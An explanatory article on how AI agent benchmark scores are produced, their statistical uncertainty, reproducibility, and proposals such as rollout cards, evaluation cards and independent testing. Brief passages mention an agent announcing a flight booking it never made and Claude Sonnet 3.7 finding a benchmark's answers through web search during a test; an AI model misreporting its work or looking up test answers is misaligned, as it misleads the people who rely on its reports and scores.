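# Reproducibility and provenance of published scores for AI agents

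## How an AI agent's score is produced and reported

An AI agent is an AI model that works through many steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line. Developers test agents on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with a rule for deciding success, and publish the result as a score, usually the percentage of tasks that the agent completed. Besides the model, the score depends on choices such as the software that runs it, the computer it works on, its time limits and how developers treat attempts that break down. The provenance of a score is the documentation that traces the published number back to all of these choices. A score is reproducible if other people can obtain it again, within a stated margin of error, from the documented procedure or the saved records.

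### One coding task from start to finish

SWE-bench Verified was long the standard coding benchmark for agents. Its 500 tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects, and each is based on a problem that somebody reported on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and that a programmer later fixed. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently of the companies that build the models, now labels this one flawed. But Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* is still a good guide to how a score is produced, because it describes the whole procedure.

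First, the evaluation code, which sets up the tasks and later grades them, starts a container, a sealed-off Linux system that holds the project's files as they stood before the fix. Epoch AI blocks the container's access to the internet. It also deletes any project history from after the date of the report, since that history includes the human programmer's solution, which an agent could copy.

The evaluator then chooses a model version and its settings, which is easy to get wrong. When Epoch AI tested OpenAI's open model gpt-oss through several hosting companies, one company never correctly received the setting for how hard the model should reason, and three configurations that were supposed to differ performed the same.

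A model cannot open a file by itself, so it relies on software called a harness, or a scaffold in many sources, for tools, memory and instructions. Epoch AI's default harness is a simple loop in which the model takes one action, then receives the output and its remaining budget before taking the next. The instructions contain the problem report and a warning not to change the project's tests. The original tests determine the grade, and a sensible rewrite could fail them if it renamed a function.

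Epoch AI lets the model read and write 2 million new tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and re-read another 20 million from its cache. An agent that goes over must submit whatever it has. Other benchmarks limit time as well. Terminal-Bench (2025), a collection of command-line tasks, requires every entrant to keep to its time limits.

A run is one attempt at one task, and its saved log is the run record. A full record has every message, tool call and output. For one statistics task, the summary line on Harbor, the platform that Terminal-Bench uses, lists the harness (Claude Code, version 2.1.123), the model (Claude Opus 4.7), five tries, a result of 0.60, a timeout error, the token counts and the cost.

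When the run ends, a grader decides whether it succeeded. SWE-bench Verified uses two sets of automated tests, according to Epoch AI's review of the benchmark. The tests that failed because of the bug must now pass, and a selection of tests that passed before must still pass. In other evaluations, the grader may be a person, a comparison with a stored answer, or an AI judge, meaning a language model that marks the result. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that ends its run by announcing that it has booked a flight. The grader should check the database for the reservation, because the agent could announce a booking it hadn't made.

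Finally, a reporting rule turns graded runs into a published number. Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks because they do not run reliably on its machines, and it reports the percentage solved of the other 484. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 tasks, and Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489. Leaving out tasks can have little effect on a score. By Epoch AI's calculation, omitting its 16 tasks would move one published score for GPT-5 Mini from 59.9% to 59.8%. Scores changed much more in February 2026, when Epoch AI upgraded its harness, environments and token limits, and the models it retested scored significantly higher. The benchmark kept its name, but comparing a score from before that month with a later one partly compares two procedures.

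### Who publishes scores and who relies on them

Model developers publish scores in their release announcements. Companies that build harnesses submit their agents to leaderboards, where a high rank gives them credibility with customers. The maintainers of a benchmark usually run its leaderboard, and some also run the tests. The SWE-bench team, for example, marks the entries that it ran or directly checked. Outside evaluators such as Epoch AI and the Holistic Agent Leaderboard at Princeton University test models that others have built.

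People use an agent's score for different purposes. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) distinguishes builders, who mainly want to know whether a change has broken something, from users choosing between models and from researchers asking where the field stands. A builder can use a badly calibrated test as long as it stays the same from week to week, but a company deciding which agent to buy needs a well-calibrated one. Regulators rely on evaluations too, and El Filali and Bedar point out that the European Union's AI Act requires them of some developers but gives little guidance on how to carry them out.

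### From graded runs to a percentage

A hypothetical agent attempts 500 tasks. It passes 380 and fails 100, and the other 20 runs crash, perhaps because a container ran out of memory. The evaluator must then decide how to handle the crashes.

| Treatment of the 20 crashes | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 380 / 500 | 76.0% |
| Leave them out | 380 / 480 | 79.2% |
| Run them again (suppose 12 pass) | 392 / 500 | 78.4% |

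All three are honest if the evaluator states the rule, and all three are used in practice. SWE-bench's *Frequently Asked Questions* defines the resolution rate as a percentage of the tasks submitted, so a task for which the agent never produced an answer is left out of the calculation. According to SWE-bench's *Evaluation Guide*, likely infrastructure failures, such as a browser that never started, stay in the total. A testing tool documented in AISBench's *SWEbench User Guide* prints one rate over all tasks and another over submitted tasks. Epoch AI resolves nearly all errors before reporting results on its public benchmarking pages, but in its comparison of hosting companies it counted errors that persisted after three retries as failures because it was measuring the hosts' reliability.

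Leaving crashes out assumes that the crashed runs would have passed as often as the rest. The best evidence on that assumption is in *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, for which Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 with the same model and harness under six allowances of computing resources. Under the strictest, 5.8% of runs crashed for infrastructure reasons; with three times the specified resources, 2.1% did. The success rate hardly changed between the two because most of the runs that had been crashing would have failed anyway, so excluding them would have inflated the agent's score. With no cap at all, crashes fell to 0.5% and the success rate was 6 points higher than under the strictest setting. But the extra memory also let the agent install large packages and try approaches that the tighter limits ruled out, which made it a somewhat different test.

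Whichever crash rule is used, the 500 tasks are only a sample of those that could have been written. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats them as a random draw from an unlimited supply of similar tasks and estimates how far the observed score is likely to be from the score on the whole supply. For pass/fail results, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score as a fraction and n is the number of tasks. With p = 0.76 and n = 500, it is 0.019, or 1.9 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, here from 72.3% to 79.7%. The standard error does not account for the choice of crash rule, which moved the score by up to 3.2 points. Adding more tasks would reduce the standard error but would not remove the difference between the rules.

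If two agents' scores each have a standard error of 1.9 points, the difference between them has a standard error of about 2.7, and a lead of less than 5.3 points could easily be due to chance. When both agents attempt the same tasks, comparing them task by task reduces this error, because they tend to fail the same tasks. With a correlation of 0.5 between their results, Miller's formula gives a standard error of 1.9 for the difference, which lowers the required lead to 3.7 points. Related tasks increase the error. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the estimate that treated the questions as independent. SWE-bench Verified takes all its tasks from 12 projects, so its scores may also be more uncertain than the simple formula suggests.

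### What repeated runs add

The 1.9 points reflect chance in both which tasks the benchmark contains and how the agent performed on them in that run. Repeating the test on the same tasks reveals only the variation between runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured this variation in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* by running three models in two harnesses, at two randomness settings, ten times each on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 runs. The best and worst of ten identical tests differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

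One model, Devstral-2, averaged 63.5% in the simpler harness at its normal setting, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points between runs. The formula gives 2.2 points for a score of that size, so differences between runs accounted for roughly a quarter of the variance and the choice of tasks for the rest. Averaging many runs would have removed only that quarter. Scores on a single task can vary much more. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of office software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense claim in its first run and 0.10 in its third.

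Repeated runs also allow scores other than the plain average. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k tries succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. For a single task with success rate p, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k equals p^k. An agent that succeeds at a task three times out of four has a pass@3 of 98% and a pass^3 of 42%.

A benchmark's average score is not enough to calculate pass@k, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds, or pass^k, the chance that all k succeed, because tasks differ in difficulty. Bjarnason and colleagues instead calculate both for each task and then average over the tasks. If an agent succeeded c times in m runs of a task, then pass@k for that task is 1 − C(m − c, k)/C(m, k) and pass^k is C(c, k)/C(m, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The model DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on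 average in a single try, and its pass@5 was 52.9% and its pass^5 was 15.5%. If every task were equally hard, the figures would have been about 88% and 0.5%. They differ because the model evidently solves some tasks nearly every time and many others almost never.

The same set of run records yields 15.5%, 34.4% or 52.9% depending on the measure, so a published score means little until the publisher says which measure it used. Pass@5 may be reasonable for a programmer who can check five candidate fixes and keep one, but pass^5 is closer to what matters for an agent that issues refunds unsupervised. In *Key Findings*, Princeton University's SAgE team found a substantial gap between pass@5 and pass^5 in every model it tested.

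This uncertainty matters most on leaderboards, where the top entries often sit a point or two apart. The Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard ranked 26 agents on 89 tasks, with at least five tries per task. A reanalysis of its public data, which treated the tasks as a sample, could not distinguish the score gap from noise in 24 of the 25 adjacent pairs. The agents ranked 5th to 13th all scored between 62% and 67%. The agents were fairly consistent from one try to the next, so the uncertainty came mostly from the small number of tasks. Treating all 52,104 runs as independent would have made the uncertainty intervals half as wide as they should be.

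The ranking still has some value. Neighbours are the hardest pairs to separate, and the same analysis failed to separate only 23% of all 325 pairs. Failing to separate two agents also does not show that they are equal. In another public comparison, *evalci* (2026) found about a third of the gaps between adjacent ranks to be statistically insignificant, so the severity of the problem varies between leaderboards. The successor board, run by Terminal-Bench, shows an error margin beside each score. In July 2026 its top two agents scored 83.4% ± 2.2 and 83.1% ± 2.0, a difference too small to justify choosing one over the other.

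### Regrading, rerunning and rebuilding

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues gave an early description of the reproducibility problem in *AI Agents That Matter* (2025, first circulated in 2024). They call a result reproducible if the code and data released with it are enough to obtain it again. When they reran published agents for programming and web browsing, many of the reported scores were higher than the best of their five attempts, and some of the baseline scores that developers had used for comparison were lower than the worst of five. The reported results for two agents counted some failed tasks as correct and also left out tasks, one for one agent and eight for the other.

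Kapoor and colleagues blamed missing standards more than bad faith. Benchmark authors supplied evaluation code that did not suit every agent, so developers wrote their own, which introduced bugs. Some developers adapted tests made for language models rather than agents, each in a different way. Cost also discouraged repeated runs. At the $4 per task that one team allowed, a single pass through the original SWE-bench of over 2,000 tasks could cost more than $8,000, and few people pay for five passes to get an error bar.

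"Reproducing" a score can mean three things, which take different amounts of work. Regrading means grading the saved outputs of the original runs again. Rerunning means running the same agent again on the same tasks with the same settings. Rebuilding means writing the test again from its published description and checking whether it gives a similar score.

Regrading an agent's saved outputs takes little effort and, with a mechanical grader, reproduces the score almost exactly. SWE-bench needs only a file listing each task's name, the model's name and the proposed code change. Small mistakes can still affect the result, such as when the user forgets to label a new evaluation and the code reuses a stored result. A successful regrade confirms that the outputs earn the score, but not that the stated model produced them under the stated conditions.

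*Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) measured how much a score changes when an agent's work is regraded and when the agent is rerun. The agents had to improve a program that predicts late flights, and the score was the chance that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. Regrading, which meant retraining and rescoring a program that an agent had delivered, reproduced its score to within about 0.0002. Rerunning six combinations of harness and model 52 times each under fixed settings gave a typical standard deviation of 0.0107, about fifty times as much. The averages of the six combinations differed by only 0.0095 from best to worst. When two combinations were compared using three runs of each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Because the study used a single task and closely matched agents, those percentages will not carry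 over to other tests, but the contrast between regrading and rerunning probably will.

Rerunning an agent may not reproduce its results exactly for several reasons, the most familiar being random sampling. A model picks each token partly by chance, and a small early difference changes what the agent reads next and then what it tries. Bjarnason and colleagues found that two runs of the same task often diverge within the first few percent of their tokens. Setting temperature, the randomness control, to zero does not prevent this, because rounding and the way servers group requests still alter the output. It can also change what the test measures. In one harness, DeepSWE-preview fell from 31.4% to 20.4% at temperature zero, and its scores still varied.

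Websites and the software packages that an agent downloads also change over time. For version 2.1, the maintainers of Terminal-Bench (2026) repaired 28 of the benchmark's 89 tasks, nine of them because something outside the benchmark had changed since they built it. Their next version, Harbor's *Terminal-Bench 3.0* (2026), has been public in unfinished form since July. They are still adding and removing tasks, so a score on it is meaningful only with a version number. The order of tasks can also affect a score. Kapoor and colleagues found that a copy of Reddit in one web benchmark limited how often an agent could post, so posting tasks run one after another were much more likely to fail.

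Outsiders cannot control which build of a hosted model they test. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka fixed the model names and harness versions, but the hosting companies chose the build behind each name and could change it at any time without the change appearing in the records. When a developer withdraws a model version, outsiders can no longer rerun the test unless the model's weights are public.

Rebuilding needs the most thorough documentation, but it works tolerably well for simple tests. Epoch AI compared four software libraries that implement GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. The libraries use different instructions and default settings, but Epoch AI reported that developers' published scores still match independent runs. Agent benchmarks have far more parts to get right, and the choice of harness alone can shift a score by more than ten points. In *RECLAIM*,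 Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) looked at machine-learning papers more generally and asked AI agents to reproduce 100 published results. The best agent reproduced 41% of the papers that came with code, data and trained weights, and the best on papers without code reproduced 15%. Part of the shortfall is due to the agents' lack of skill, and the two groups contained different papers, so the figures are only a rough guide to how much missing code lowers the success rate.

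These difficulties can arise even when no one intends to mislead, but people often have reason to want a high score. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. When a high benchmark score attracts customers or earns a place at the top of a leaderboard, developers have a reason to raise the score without improving the agent's ability.

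Proposals for making scores more trustworthy take three main forms. Whoever runs a test could publish the full record of it, an independent party could run the test instead of the developer, or benchmark designers could make the tests harder to cheat.

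## The case for publishing the full record of a test

Two reports gave SWE-bench Verified scores about ten points apart for what appeared to be the same model. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, describe spending an afternoon on the reports and the benchmark's code without managing to work out which score to cite. The testers had used different harnesses, and the maintainers of the official harness had since changed its version label, so it was hard to tell which version had produced one of the scores. Moghadasi and Ghaderi don't blame either tester, but they complain that neither had published enough for a reader to decide whether the two scores were comparable.

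*Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) makes the fullest argument for publishing run records, which it calls rollout records. Once a tester discards the records, nobody can tell whether a gap between two scores comes from the agents or from the evaluation code. The paper's example is LLaMA-65B, an older language model that scored 63.7 on the multiple-choice exam MMLU under one team's evaluation code and 48.8 under another's. Neither team had published the prompts and outputs that an outsider would need to recompute one score by the other's method.

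Rerunning a test is a poor substitute for its full record, because it costs as much as the original run and the model or its tools may have changed since. For agents, Masters and colleagues write, "an unpreserved rollout batch is in practice a lost rollout batch." They therefore treat "rollout records, not reported scores, as the unit of reproducibility". Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's results support this view, since they reproduced scores far more closely by regrading than by rerunning.

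Records also let people ask questions that the original testers did not. From the public logs of MAESTRO, a test suite for teams of agents, Masters and colleagues calculated that the median failed run used 78,523 tokens and the median successful run 11,586. This pattern can't be seen from the success rate alone, though it doesn't show that the extra discussion caused the failures, because harder tasks may take longer. Masters and colleagues also report that, in the data from a safety benchmark called GAP, 1,002 of 4,855 replies that graders had marked as safe came with a forbidden tool call. They present this as a new analysis, but it is a less impressive example because the title of the original GAP paper already stated that safe text does not guarantee safe tool calls.

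### What twelve benchmark papers left out

In May 2026 Moghadasi and Ghaderi measured how much benchmark papers disclose about their own tests. They chose eight papers that introduced agent benchmarks and four that introduced older, static ones such as MMLU. For each paper and its public code, an auditor marked five fields as disclosed (1), partly disclosed (0.5) or absent (0). The paper's score was the unweighted average of the fields that applied.

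| Field | What a full mark requires | Mean, agent benchmarks | Mean, older benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark identity | Version, number of tasks, grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harness specification | Harness version, instructions, tools, stopping rule, fixed environment image | 0.44 | does not apply |
| Inference settings | Sampling method and attempts per task | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | Tokens, dollars or running time | 0.00 | 0.50 |
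| Failure breakdown | Named categories with counts, tied to tasks | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| All applicable fields | | 0.38 | 0.66 |

None of the eight agent papers reported what it cost to run the models. None identified the exact version of its environment image, the packaged system from which each container starts. Some gave a tag, a label such as "latest" that the maintainers can move to a different image at any time. The auditor wanted a digest, a fingerprint computed from the image that changes if anything inside the image changes. A reader who follows the instructions for OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, may download a different system next year from the one OSWorld originally used.

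The original SWE-bench paper scored 0.20. AgentBench scored highest among the agent papers, at 0.70, because it included a table that sorted failures into five types. Every zero was for an omission, and Moghadasi and Ghaderi found no false statements. They therefore recommend that harnesses write the disclosure automatically, and they don't expect stricter peer review to help much.

The gap between the two groups is less certain than the low marks of the agent papers. One auditor did all the scoring in a single pass, and had only the abstract and code repository for two of the agent papers. The marking was also uneven. MBPP, an older programming benchmark, received full marks for cost because its paper reported the computing used in training, but SWE-bench received zero even though its paper reported training time. Giving MBPP a zero too would lower the older group's mean from 0.66 to 0.59.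 Removing the harness field, which only agent papers have, would slightly lower their mean, to 0.36, although Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that the field pulls those papers down. The missing costs and digests are easier to verify, and a second auditor would probably confirm them. But these findings concern the papers that introduced the benchmarks, and developers who publish scores on those benchmarks today may disclose more or less.

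### Rollout Cards

As a remedy, Masters and colleagues propose the rollout card, a bundle of files that a tester publishes with a score. Its main part is a record of the run in five logs, which cover the agent's actions and its tools' results, the tasks and subtasks, the dependencies between them, every change of state, and any added notes. Large files go in a separate folder. A manifest lists the format version and a hash of the contents, which lets a reader detect later edits. Entries in the logs of actions and state changes are never altered or removed, so corrections are added as new entries. A crash is recorded as a change of state, so the failed run stays visible.

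The card also states the reporting rule behind each published number. Each entry gives the rule's name, its code or version, its settings and the parts of the record that it uses. The entry also includes a "drops manifest", which lists what the rule leaves out, such as excluded runs or ignored fields. If a tester excludes 20 crashed runs from a score, the manifest has to list them. If the rule uses only the final pass or fail, the manifest shows that it ignores timing, so anyone studying speed knows to go back to the full record. Software can compile much of this list by logging which fields the scoring script opens, but the publisher has to describe some omissions by hand.

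Masters and colleagues examined 50 public code repositories that compute benchmark scores or training results. None reported the number of failed, crashed or skipped runs beside the headline score. In 11 cases the code absorbed serious failures into the score, in 31 it dropped them without a visible count, and in 9 it logged them somewhere else. (The cases add up to 51 because one repository handled failures in two ways.) For example, if a container times out during a SWE-bench task, the benchmark's own code counts a failure. SWE-agent, a popular harness, instead removes the crashed run from the file it submits for grading, which reduces the total by one. Masters and colleagues picked the repositories deliberately and included training software, so the result is not an estimate for all agent evaluations, but an unlucky selection is unlikely to explain why none of the 50 reported these runs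 beside the score.

They then regraded saved outputs under different rules. Scores on simple tests changed little, by 0.6 points on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and by 1.0 on GPQA, a set of science questions. On BrowseComp, which tests web research, four graders gave scores up to 4.2 points apart. The largest change, 20.9 points, was on MLE-Bench, where agents enter machine-learning competitions. Agents beat the median human entrant in 34.2% of cases and won gold in 13.3%. This is a poor example of a hidden reporting rule, because nobody would expect those two figures to match. The result on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, is more worrying. Scores changed by 16.9 points depending on whether the grader checked the final state of the database or compared the agent's tool calls with an expected list, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet swapped places.

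Records can also show that a reporting rule affects a result less than a sceptic might suspect. SWE-bench's public store of submissions on Amazon S3 includes the run records of two harnesses, SWE-agent and Agentless, both running GPT-4o. Agentless led by 15.6 points on SWE-bench Verified. But SWE-agent had submitted no code change for 50 of the 500 tasks, compared with 4 for Agentless, and the ranking counted these as failures. When Masters and colleagues scored only the submitted changes, Agentless still led by 13.3 points.

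Masters and colleagues also list 37 cases in which two programs, or two settings of one program, report success, cost or time differently. Only five compare rules on the same output, so the list is better evidence that conventions vary than of how much they distort scores. A card also doesn't stop a tester from choosing the most flattering measure or publishing only some of the runs.

### Evaluation Cards and the format beneath them

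A rollout card helps a reader who already has one score in front of them. Someone comparing many scores has to collect them from leaderboards, papers and company blogs that all use different formats. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, offer a common file format and a public database, which held more than 200,000 results in May 2026. Each file has up to five blocks:

- who produced the result, and whether they built the model
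- which model they tested, and through which hosting company or software
- the settings
- the scores, with the scale and whether higher is better
- optionally, the individual outputs, which for agents can include every tool call

Converters translate the logs of three common testing programs into this format. When two sources disagree, as with the LLaMA scores, the database keeps both. Contributors may leave most fields blank, because a stricter standard would have excluded most existing results, but as a result many details are missing. The hosting company or software is unknown in 98% of rows, although it can affect the score.

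In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) build on this database and add descriptions of the benchmarks and models. To decide what a card should contain, they reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice, extracted 730 recommendations, and interviewed evaluators, engineers and policy staff (10 people according to the abstract, 12 according to the main text). Each card presents four signals. The reproducibility signal flags missing settings needed to repeat the test, and the completeness signal gives the share of 28 documentation fields filled in for the benchmark. The provenance signal shows whether the developer or an outsider reported the score, along with known risks of the benchmark. The comparability signal marks cases where scores for the same model and benchmark differ by more than 5% between setups or reporters. The cards give no grades or pass marks. Researchers can open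 a detailed view, and a plain-language summary gives the same information to regulators and other readers.

When Reuel and colleagues applied the cards to about 102,000 results, 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure lacked at least one basic setting. None of the results for agent benchmarks included the evaluation plan or the limits placed on the agent. In the 180 cases where both the developer and an outsider had reported a score, outsiders reported an average of 16.6% of the basic settings and developers reported 0.0%. Only 1.8% of model and benchmark pairs had scores from more than one party, so readers can rarely compare one party's score with another's.

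These percentages partly depend on how complete the database is. A developer may have stated a setting in a long PDF that nobody copied into the file, and some of the fields for agents are so new that few people would have known to fill them in. The figures are a better measure of what a reader can find in one place than of what developers have ever disclosed.

### Ganhotra's audit trail

Complete run records are of limited use if the benchmark's tasks are faulty. This is the concern of Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, published in November. Ganhotra, who also contributed to Every Eval Ever, proposes a single norm, "no leaderboard without an audit trail", and wants the following to accompany every score:

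- how people reviewed the benchmark by hand, and what they removed
- any requirements that the tests enforce but the task descriptions leave out, such as a particular function name
- what the maintainers did to limit leakage of the answers, and how much uncertainty remains
- a second score on the cleaner part of the benchmark, where there is one

OpenAI recommended replacing SWE-bench Verified with SWE-Bench Pro. In July 2026, it audited SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks, found about 30% of them broken and withdrew the recommendation. As Ganhotra points out, OpenAI published the finding without the labels for individual tasks. Without those labels, other people can't remove the broken tasks and recalculate old scores.

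Ganhotra would also apply the norm to companies' private benchmarks. In its announcement of GPT-5.5, OpenAI reported a score of 73.1% on a benchmark called "Expert-SWE (Internal)" but did not describe the tasks or how anyone had vetted them. The score therefore has almost no provenance, however carefully OpenAI ran the test.

### A model disclosure for one score

The proposals overlap enough to combine into one form. The example below fills it in with invented values for the hypothetical agent that passed 380 of 500 tasks, failed 100 and crashed on 20.

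| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Score | 76.0% (380 of 500), standard error 1.9 points |
| Tester | The agent's developer |
| Benchmark | SWE-bench Verified, exact code version, all 500 tasks |
| Grader | The benchmark's own tests, exact code version, no partial credit |
| Harness | Name and version; command line, file editor and submit tool; limit of 100 steps |
| Instructions | Full text, or a hash if the text is confidential |
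| Environment | Digest of every container image; no internet access |
| Model | Exact name, hosting company, run dates of 3–5 November 2026 |
| Settings | Temperature 1.0, high reasoning effort, at most 32,000 output tokens per reply, no fixed random seed, one attempt per task |
| Cost | 400 million input and 10 million output tokens; 20,000 tool calls; 150 machine-hours; $900 at $2 and $10 per million tokens |
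| Failures | 71 wrong solutions, 17 over the step limit, 9 tool errors, 3 refusals; also 20 container crashes |
| Reporting rule | Crashes count as failures; excluding them gives 79.2%; link to the scoring code |
| Run records | All 500, with hashes; passwords removed from two |
| Benchmark review | List of 100 tasks that reviewers found faulty; 78.0% on the other 400 (312 solved) |
| Leakage | Project history after the bug report deleted; training data not checked |

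The entries from the benchmark down to the failures mostly follow a template by Moghadasi and Ghaderi. The run date helps identify which build a hosted model's name referred to. The reporting rule and run records come from Rollout Cards, the identity of the tester comes from Every Eval Ever, and the last two rows come from Ganhotra's list. A leaderboard could accept this form with each submission and show any blank entries next to the score, without running any model.

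A completed form still contains only the tester's own claims. The checking program that Moghadasi and Ghaderi supply catches a missing field or text where a number belongs, but it would accept a temperature of 999. Other people need the run records to check the failure counts and the score.

### Cost, trade secrets and leaked answers

The first objection is that documentation takes time and money. Moghadasi and Ghaderi reply that a team has to set up its harness only once, and each result then adds almost no time or expense. Their additions to two open-source harnesses are about 30 lines each. The records also need little storage. The τ-bench records that Masters and colleagues released take up about 91 kilobytes per run, and the MAESTRO logs take up about 4 megabytes. At the larger size, a test of 500 runs would need about 2 gigabytes.

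Running agents is far more expensive. Princeton's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs and published all the logs, so other researchers can study them without paying for the runs again. Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating just the evaluations in their database would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. These replies address computing costs better than staff time. Someone still has to search the records for personal data, passwords and material under restrictive licences, and the 30 lines of code and the storage figures don't account for that work.

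Commercial developers have a different worry, that competitors could use a full run record to copy an agent's instructions and the way it uses its tools. Rollout cards let a publisher remove parts of a record, restrict access to it or release only a description, provided that the card states what is missing and why. A hash of the instructions also lets a developer prove later that it did not change them, though outsiders can't rerun the test from a hash. Some companies already publish part of the record. According to Chlebus, in *The Science and Practice of Open and Scalable LLM Evaluations*, NVIDIA has released its exact prompts, sampling settings and scoring configuration with each new model since Nemotron 3 Nano. But NVIDIA also gives away the weights of its Nemotron models, so it has less to protect than a company that sells access to a closed model. The argument for secrecy is reasonable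 for instructions and tools but much weaker for the number of crashes, the run date or the cost, which reveal little about how an agent works.

The hardest problem with publishing full records is that they can leak answers. A record of a successful run contains the task and a working solution, and once online, it can end up in a model's training data. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) gives training leakage as one reason for abandoning that benchmark. Agents can also find answers during a test. Kirgis (2025), in *A Few Insights from the Analysis of Over 2,000 AI Agent Logs*, describes a run in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 came across the benchmark's dataset in a web search, opened the page and found the answer.

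Publishing the full record of a test does less harm when the answers are already public. The correct fixes for SWE-bench Verified were on GitHub before the benchmark existed, so run records expose relatively little more. For a held-out set, whose tasks the maintainers keep secret, publishing the records would reveal the tasks and end the secrecy that makes the test useful. The maintainers could still publish the settings, costs, failure counts and reporting rule, and show the records only to people who agree to keep them private. Everyone else would have to trust those people's account of the test.

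## The case for testing by an independent party

A test result is easier to trust when the person reporting it gains nothing from a high score. A developer that tests its own agent gains a great deal from one, and it makes many choices during the process, including whether to publish the score at all. Even without cheating, a team will inflate the score if it looks for bugs only after bad results or settles every doubtful choice in its own favour. Publishing the full record of a test lets readers inspect that test, but it doesn't reveal others that the developer ran and didn't report.

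A tester with no stake in the result can put every agent through the same procedure. It can also keep the tasks secret from every developer, which a developer testing its own agent cannot do.

Developers and independent testers can get quite different scores on the same test. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI ran the same test 16 times and got an average of 55%, with a standard error of 3 points. It attributed the gap to different settings but couldn't say which ones, because testers often don't report their prompt or temperature. Independent runs have matched developers' later scores on GPQA Diamond, and without those runs readers wouldn't know that a ten-point gap is not typical.

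### ARC Prize Verified

ARC Prize, a nonprofit that François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded in 2024, maintains ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles that people can solve without special knowledge. In the first two versions, a model sees a puzzle and returns a grid as its answer. In ARC-AGI-3, it plays small games whose rules it has to work out. ARC Prize (2025) launched its Verified program in November 2025, arguing that self-reported scores used such different data and prompts that nobody could compare them. ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* sets out how the program works.

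ARC Prize decides which models to test. A commercial model qualifies if its developer's service earns more than $10 million a month, on the theory that a company with so many paying customers needs a model that is good at more than the benchmark. Smaller developers can post results on a separate community leaderboard, but ARC Prize does not normally verify them.

Staff then write a configuration file with the model's name, reasoning level and token limits, and run the test with publicly available code. They give the model only the extra tools listed in the file, and they keep web search off because a query could leak a secret task. ARC-AGI-3 has two harnesses with separately labelled results, and the choice of harness can greatly change a model's score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's best score was 62.7% under one harness and 99.9% under the other.

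ARC Prize's tasks come in three sets. Anyone can download the public set. Verified scores come from a "semi-private" set, which ARC Prize keeps off the internet but has to send to the developer's servers because the model runs there. Developers must agree not to retain the data. The third set is fully private and used for ARC Prize's own competition, and only a few trusted people can see it.

ARC Prize publishes a score within 30 days of finishing the test, or within 30 days of the model's release if the model wasn't yet public when tested. Sponsors can't delay publication. For public tasks, ARC Prize also releases the model's outputs, costs and individual scores, and for ARC-AGI-3 it posts replays of the games. It promises to explain why if it leaves out a reasoning level.

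Outside programmers can also have ARC Prize verify an open-source agent. They submit a notebook that runs with one click in under 12 hours, and ARC Prize checks the code for anything that would log the tasks or send them to an unknown service. It then swaps in the secret tasks, runs the notebook and compares the result with the agent's public score. The two scores must be within 10 percentage points of each other on ARC-AGI-1, 3 on ARC-AGI-2 and 15 on ARC-AGI-3. A larger gap may mean that the programmers tuned the agent to the public tasks.

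This check is weakest on ARC-AGI-3. The public tasks are harder than the secret ones, so an agent with no unfair advantage on the public tasks should score higher on the secret ones. But the rule limits only the size of the gap, not its direction, so an agent that scored 14 points lower on the secret tasks would still pass.

Board members and staff must disclose shares, advisory roles and past or pending jobs at any company whose models ARC Prize tests, and they take no part in decisions about that company. A panel of three academics, Todd Gureckis, Melanie Mitchell and Vishal Misra, reviews the policy and the scoring method. The board also consults the panel when it suspects someone of manipulating a result, and can remove the score and ban the entrant permanently. The panel does not review every result, so readers still rely on the staff for any particular score.

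ARC Prize's practice also does not always match the policy. The policy caps the cost of a run at $10,000, yet all 12 results that ARC Prize listed for GPT-6 Astra cost more than that, from $17,332 to $49,791. In addition, ARC Prize bases each score on a single run. Under the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 35.2% with reasoning turned off and 17.5% with low reasoning effort. With one run of each, it is hard to tell whether a little reasoning hurt the model's performance or the low-effort run scored lower by chance.

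### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

ARC Prize tests models on its own puzzles. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), from Princeton University's SAgE team, runs a range of existing benchmarks, a few of which HAL's authors helped build. When the team reviewed earlier work, it found that only two of its nine benchmarks had results for four or more of its chosen models with the same harness. Readers therefore couldn't tell from most published scores which model was better.

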